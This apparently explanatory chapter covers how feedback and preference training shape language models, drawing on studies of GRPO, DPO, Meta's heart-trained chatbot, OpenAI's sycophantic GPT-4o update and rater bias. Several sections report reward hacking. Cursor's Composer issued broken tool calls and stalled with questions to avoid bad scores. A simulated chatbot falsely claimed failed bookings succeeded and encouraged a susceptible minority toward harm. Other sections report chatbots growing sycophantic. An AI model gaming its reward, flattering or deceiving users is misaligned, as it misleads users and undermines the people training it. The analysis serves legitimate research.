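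Punishing wrong answers can also hold back correct ones. Each action in the three-action example has its own score, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, and a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a correct one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO sometimes left correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), ignoring the wrong answers raised the probability of the correct ones for most questions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows that the problem is worse when wrong answers resemble correct ones, or when the model already gave the wrong answers a low probability.

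A similar problem occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely. Suppose both start at 40%. If the preferred answer falls to 20% and the rejected one to 2%, DPO's objective has improved because the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 20% to 78%.

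*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. This can be harmless if the probability goes to answers with the same meaning. But in models trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model, so raising one while lowering the other has little net effect on what they have in common. The remaining change can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

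The same thing happened when the researchers used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a term that rewarded the preferred answers directly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers the related explanation that DPO does not fully account for answers missing from the comparisons. It proposes a correction to the training objective.

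### What is an untried action worth?

Some agents choose by comparing estimates of what each place or action is worth, and designers often set the starting estimates to zero. If the first action earns −0.5, every untried action looks better, so the agent tries something else. If it earns +0.5, the agent repeats it, even if another action would have earned +1. Criticism can make an agent permanently abandon a good option, as in the hot stove effect, but it also leads the agent to explore other options.

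Praise encourages exploration if it is lower than the value the agent initially assigns to each action, and discourages it if it is higher. For example, if every action starts at +1, a reward of +0.5 lowers the estimated value of the action just taken, so the agent tries others.

Knox and Stone suspect this is why general praise still caused problems in the continuing version of their water-finding task, where positive circuits were no longer the problem. Some robots planned by simulating paths from their current position, so they mostly updated nearby cells. These robots were much less likely to reach the water ten times than robots that kept every cell up to date (p = 0.0001).

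All values started at zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and average praise of 0.5 per step, wandering among familiar cells is worth about 50, while a cell whose value the robot has never updated still has an estimated value of zero. Maps of the learned values showed many distant cells still at zero. If the robot never went near the water, its trainer could not praise it there, so it could not learn the rewards that might have led it there.

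The robot that planned locally also made fewer updates, typically 589 per step compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result, because four times as many updates would have extended its full search by less than one step. But their own explanation is also uncertain. Among the 19 trainers of these robots, those who gave a higher ratio of praise to punishment were not significantly less successful (ρ = 0.19, p = 0.45). The study also did not vary the starting values, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

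Knox and Stone suggest starting with more optimistic predictions of the trainer's reward, but warn against too much optimism. A robot that expects great rewards everywhere will keep exploring even when its trainer praises the right route, so it will seem to ignore her. A more modest option is to assume that an untried action will earn the average reward. In the example above, the robot would then value unfamiliar cells at about 50 as well, so general praise would no longer favour the familiar ones. They left this idea for future work.

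## What happened when chatbots were trained on thumbs and hearts?

Meta and OpenAI have each published an account of training a chatbot on users' thumbs or heart reactions. Meta's chatbot received up to 28% more heart reactions, but it scored lower for helpfulness and began saying goodbye for no reason. OpenAI's chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so Meta's experiment is better evidence of how training on this feedback affects a chatbot.

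### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with whether new users came back. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The correlation may not be causal, since people who enjoy chatting may both leave more hearts and return more often.

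About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers assembled a million replies and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough examples to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as 0, whether the user had hated it, found it useful or given it no thought. The oversampling probably did little harm. If the other replies were a random sample, oversampling adds about 4.7 to every reply's log-odds of a heart and leaves the order of the replies unchanged. The chatbot then learned from the best-scoring of four candidate replies, and that choice depends mainly on their order.

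The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

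They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three and varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
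| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means 280 extra hearts per million messages, but the training changed the chatbot's manner for everyone. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 19%.

Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are informative. The gap between the first and last versions is 0.25, which means the helpfulness model gives the first version's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred.

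Most visibly, replies became bubblier in tone and had more exclamation marks, though they were about as long as before. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also picked up a habit of saying goodbye, because people often leave a heart as a friendly end to a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight overused closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn.

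The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight and considered that version free of visible reward hacking, meaning tricks that raise the score without improving the answer. That judgment seems generous, because the version's rate of "bye" had nearly tripled and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example comparing the lower-weight version with the baseline, the user greets the chatbot and the high-scoring reply is that it was nice chatting.

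### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

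OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the weights on them shape the result. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so they may have had some influence before April. OpenAI doesn't explain in either account how the new reward differed from the earlier use.

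Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually, but changes that look fine individually can favour flattery when combined. Suppose the old rewards favoured an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any two of them would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.1, but with all three the flattering answer would win by 0.1. The last change would then be partly to blame, along with the other two.

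OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of two models that differ only in the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later described as the wrong call.

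Press reports describe a stronger warning than OpenAI does. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees as saying that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, staff had doubts and the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

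The user test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests, and it had also trained the update partly on thumbs. If a model has learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts approval. Meta's live test had the same weakness because it measured hearts, and the researchers found the goodbyes by reading replies.

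OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. In its first statement, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. And if the press reports are right, HH had already won on daily returns, so users coming back does not guarantee that a model is good for them.

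### Good answers that nobody loves

One explanation for Meta's results is that people give hearts only to answers that delight them. A correct answer about a tax form and a wrong one will usually both get no heart, so both count as 0. The reward model is therefore trained on many examples of what charms people and few that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. This would help explain why it was weak on facts and why training mainly changed the chatbot's tone. The uncopied answers that Wang and colleagues studied raise the same problem.

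People give hearts far more readily to warm replies and farewells than to useful, dull replies. This bias differs from ordinary generosity, because people who leave a heart on one message in a thousand aren't praising too freely.

A thumbs-down button lets users record criticism, but they can use it to criticize correct answers. Suppose 1,000 users each make a false claim. If the chatbot corrects them, 20 click thumbs-up and 40 click thumbs-down because they are annoyed. If it agrees with them, 50 click thumbs-up, and only 10 discover the error and click thumbs-down.

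| Chatbot's response | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Up minus down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Agrees with the user | 50 | 10 | +40 |

When only thumbs-up are counted, agreeing leads by 30. Counting thumbs-down as well doubles the lead to 60. More criticism in the data helps only if people direct it at bad answers.

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that users like being agreed with when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for answers that validate the user in three datasets of human comparisons. Valence skew could therefore have contributed to the GPT-4o failure, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it was the main cause.

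### Different signals teach different habits

Clicks are one way to judge a conversation from the user's reaction. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several other signals, using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. For each signal, they trained a model to predict which replies would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the trained model picked the one with the highest score.

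Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled their other properties. The second column below gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the user did next | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
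| Replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Wrote at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Wrote at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply gave the most controversial messages, possibly because a provoked user is likely to answer back. Selecting for joy halved the number of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

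Joy and hearts are both signs of pleasure, but training on joy made a chatbot ask for information more often, while training on hearts halved the follow-up questions from Meta's chatbot. A likely reason is that joy counted only if the user wrote at least five more words, so a reply that ended the conversation earned no reward, whereas a user can send a heart while saying goodbye. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the timing of praise can matter as much as the praise itself.

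Training on criticism can also go wrong. The coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on how users respond to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Cursor's Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two ways the model learned to avoid bad scores. In the first, the training software initially discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a malformed command to read a file or run a program), so Composer began issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

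If success earns +1 and failure −1, trying a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average. A broken call gets the example discarded, which earns 0, so Composer scores better on average by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less frequent and changed the reward.

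Meta's thumbs models, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. The difference comes from how training treats a reply that gets no reaction. Training discourages such a reply as a missed opportunity if the model can mostly gain praise, but the reply is a safe result if the model mostly risks criticism.

By 2026, developers had drawn different conclusions about training directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel*, from Meta, judged models of user signals unsuitable as a direct reward. It used two of them, one predicting a thumbs-up and the other whether the user would continue the conversation, only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Part of the reason was the failed release of the chatbot's twelfth version. Meta's reward model rated that version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, yet one of the company's two engagement measures fell by 2.9%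 and the other barely moved.

Cursor kept training on user reactions. In its test of an earlier model, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. That argument is reasonable for code, which users can run, but weaker for advice or reassurance, where the user may never discover the fault.

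### Learning which users to please

A model trained on clicks might also learn to treat users differently depending on what they approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their training method needed only individual conversations marked good or bad, which is how companies receive thumbs ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

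In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them to do it. When only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention that these users were gullible.

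Even a group this small can affect training, because a chatbot gets more approval if it treats that group differently. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve of caution and two approve of encouragement. A chatbot that is cautious with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and give each the response it approves of gets all 100. Overall approval rises only from 98% to 100%, so a company watching the total would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% of such users from the original model.

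Criticism can discourage honesty. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip. When the researchers had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety data did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data.

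Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided what those users would approve of. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to single out a small, susceptible group if one exists and the model can recognise its members. We can't infer from it how many real users would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement.

Clicks from real users give some reason for concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude's users, potentially distorting conversations received above-average approval. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorting beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held it and expressed no regret, so they are unlikely to give a thumbs-down later. The study also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour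 helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing users' clicks with a trained judge would not reliably remove the problem.

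## Do human ratings cause sycophancy?

Human ratings probably make chatbots somewhat more sycophantic, but they are unlikely to be the only cause. On average, raters prefer agreement only slightly, though the preference is much stronger in some settings. Three small open models were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it, and training with AI judges instead of human raters can also produce sycophancy.

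### The case against the raters

The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and training then makes the chatbot agree more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first broad evidence for this explanation.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

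All five chatbots had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't prove the feedback caused their sycophancy. So the researchers analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

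In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction was written by a person and included no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but the sycophantic answer still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

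Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their errors suggest that persuasive writing fooled them, not that they enjoyed being agreed with.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to their tastes. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers thought earlier training had probably contributed too.

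### When the rater is the one being flattered

People may judge flattery differently when it is aimed at them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or challenged them.

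Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the live chats, the difference in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

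The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so people may have marked down criticism as much as they rewarded flattery. A neutral condition would have been hard to create, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

These results are more relevant to the thumbs and star ratings that users leave than to paid comparisons, where the annotator usually has no personal stake. They are consistent with the idea that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so a user could reward flattery while sincerely trying to rate the quality of the advice.

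### What reward models learn

Fein and colleagues also tested whether their five reward models would favor an answer that a user had suggested. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, to rule out cases where it favored the user's answer because it couldn't identify the right one.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
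| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

Two of these models use Llama 3.1 8B as their base, yet one sided with users who were wrong nearly twice as often as the other. Their reward training probably explains much of that difference. But the three Skywork models also differed from one another despite sharing a training procedure, so the base model seems to matter too.

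In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models directly with people. They wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, then made two versions of an answer to each, one with added agreement and flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models chose it slightly less often. Although these rates were similar, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 41% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

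Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

### Sometimes the user is right

Agreement is sometimes warranted, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined what users had claimed as well as whether the preferred answer agreed with them. Their AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it, and classified the claim as, for example, valid, contested or invalid.

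They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which includes the comparisons Sharma and colleagues had analysed, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The margin in the table is how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

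| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Overall margin (points)** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
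| Margin on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall result for HH-RLHF is close to that of Sharma and colleagues, who found effects of up to about 6 points. If ties count as half a win for each side, a margin of 10.6 points means the more agreeable answer wins 55.3% of the time, about 5 points above chance. The two studies therefore differ mainly in interpretation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that raters often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, such as on valid factual claims.

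Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Its voters strongly preferred answers that validated invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits the idea that people rate flattery more highly when they are the ones being flattered. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so we can't be sure this explains the gap.

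The margins for particular kinds of claim are also less certain than the overall ones, because the study reports any category with more than 100 examples. If a category had only slightly more than 100 and half were ties, sampling error could move its margin by about 13 points either way. A margin of −2.3 would then be compatible with no preference, but a margin of +23.4 would not.

Human ratings can cause sycophancy even when raters have good reason to prefer agreement. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they removed the internal signal for agreeing with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

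### How a small preference can grow

Margins of a few points may sound harmless, but training can magnify them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how much. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a false claim with probability *p*. If training reaches the best policy under the usual RLHF objective, that probability changes by:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

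Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty in that objective. Sycophancy increases if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

This gives a rough sense of how much Meta's margins could increase agreement. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.3% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.21. If every agreeing answer had that advantage and β were 0.1, training would raise the rate of agreement from 50% to 89%. The margin in Community Alignment would raise it only to 57%.

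This calculation assumes that the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good. If raters also gave a correction 0.3 points for accuracy, it would score 0.09 points higher than agreement, and the same training would cut agreement from 50% to 30%. So a slight preference for agreement matters most when raters don't notice or value the correction.

The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false claim. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the gap of 0.21 would raise the rate to about 8%. Training would have few sycophantic answers to reinforce.

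Average rewards can also be misleading, because a few very high-scoring answers can dominate *m*₁. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. The agreeing answers average only 0.1, less than the corrections. If the model starts at 50% agreement, training with β = 1 lowers agreement to 49%, but training with β = 0.5, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raises it to 67%.

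In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement with false beliefs on a nontrivial share of prompts, and that this predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. Human ratings could therefore still cause sycophancy even if the average preference for agreement in the data is weak.

### AI judges that value empathy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined amplification in a separate experiment, using AI judges instead of human raters. They started with 3,602 values that AI models express in conversation and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A language model then wrote a rubric (a set of grading instructions) for each value. The instructions given to the model didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics clearly encouraged it. The social harmony rubric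 rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each rubric, and again under a rubric that favoured the opposite of the value. They then tested how often the models wrongly agreed with users.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
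| Stressed its opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between stressing a value and stressing its opposite averaged 2.95 points and had the same sign for all 20 values. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so training gradually amplified what the judges rewarded.

Compared with the neutral judge, however, stressing the value added only 2 points. The researchers had also picked values likely to cause trouble. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can produce sycophancy without a human rater, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

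Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When the same researchers put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. A profile of someone else had little effect.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If human ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when a model starts learning from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for this rise in three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The base model, which only continues text, goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers before preference training.

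The researchers used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argued back. The second measured how often it took the user's side on politics, philosophy or language research. The third measured how much it validated users who wanted personal advice.

| Test | Model | Base model | Before preference training | After preference training |
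|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing back | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

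In every row, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those four involved OLMo 3. Across all nine, the average change was +0.3 points.

The 92% figure slightly understates the effect, because a model that picked sides at random would score 50% on the opinion test. If we measure from 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its eventual sycophancy before preference training. SmolLM3 already agreed with users 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

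OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training. Its developers then used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and its score rose another 11.7 points. Human approval can't directly explain this later increase.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Preference data and supervised examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from supervised fine-tuning.

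This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone. The number of examples doesn't measure how much each one changed the model. In all three preference datasets, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preferences did favour this pattern.

### Two kinds of giving in

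*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why researchers disagree about where sycophancy starts. The team tested 13 versions of five open model families on multiple-choice questions, distinguishing between deferring to a claim in the original question and giving up an answer when the user objects.

All the base models deferred to claims, and they already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. To measure this, the researchers calculated how far a claim reduced the model's lead for its own answer:

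push = lead before the claim − lead after it

The lead is the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the suggested one. If the lead is 1 and the claim shifts it by 2 toward the suggested answer, the model switches. If the lead is 3, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. Later training made the leads 2 to 20 times as large, so models could switch less often even though the claims shifted the leads just as much.

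The pattern was different when users objected to an answer. After a user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models kept their correct answers, while every model with later training gave them up more often than its base model did. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give up correct answers less often but OLMo 2 more often.

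Consistent with the Tülu 3 result, Yang and colleagues found that preference training made the model less likely to back down. The two studies' results for base models seem to conflict, since base models often backed down in Yang and colleagues' test. This is probably because users in that test gave increasingly elaborate arguments and citations, while the objection in the other test contained no argument. A base model that defers to claims in its prompt could back down when the user gives an argument but not when the user objects without one.

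In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and warned that they don't measure the same thing. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

### Can we clear the raters?

The training-stage studies don't directly test human ratings. The three recipes that Yang and colleagues examined relied largely on AI models for their preference data. We therefore can't infer from a small effect of preference training in these models what would happen with human raters, especially users judging advice about their own lives.

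The models were also small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues read only the letter that a model chose, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. Commercial developers may also train harder on preferences than these recipes did, which would increase the effect of a slight preference for agreement.

Human ratings may have influenced the small models before their own preference training began. Many of the supervised examples came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If human raters had made those models more sycophantic, the small models could have picked it up by training on their answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the companies don't publish their full training recipes. As a first check, they scored one public collection of human preferences and found less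 of the sycophancy pattern in it than in the small models' own supervised or preference data. That collection may not resemble the companies' private ratings, however.

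## Can the skew be corrected?

Developers can correct some skews, but usually only with information that the ratings don't contain. If a rater approves of nearly everything, developers can't tell from her ratings alone whether she is lenient or the behaviour is good. Better ways of collecting feedback can supply the missing information. An algorithm can also use an assumption in its place, but then the correction depends on how accurate the assumption is.

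### Kind raters and good chatbots

In this invented example, two chatbots each give 100 answers, and each has its own rater.

| | Good chatbot, accurate rater | Mediocre chatbot, lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 60 |
| Bad answers | 10 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up for good answers | 90 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up for bad answers | 0 | 30 |
| **Total thumbs-up** | 90 | 90 |
| **Total thumbs-down** | 10 | 10 |

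Both companies see the same clicks. More clicks from the same raters would make the 90% figure more precise but would not show whether the chatbot is right 90% or 60% of the time.

A company can find out by mixing in answers whose quality it already knows. Suppose each rater also sees 100 answers with planted errors. The accurate rater approves none of them and the lenient one approves 75. The company can then work back to the chatbot's true success rate:

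share of good answers = (p − f) / (h − f)

Here *p* is the share of the chatbot's answers that the rater approves, *f* is the share of known bad answers she approves, and *h* is the share of known good answers she approves. If the lenient rater approves every good answer, the result is (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6.

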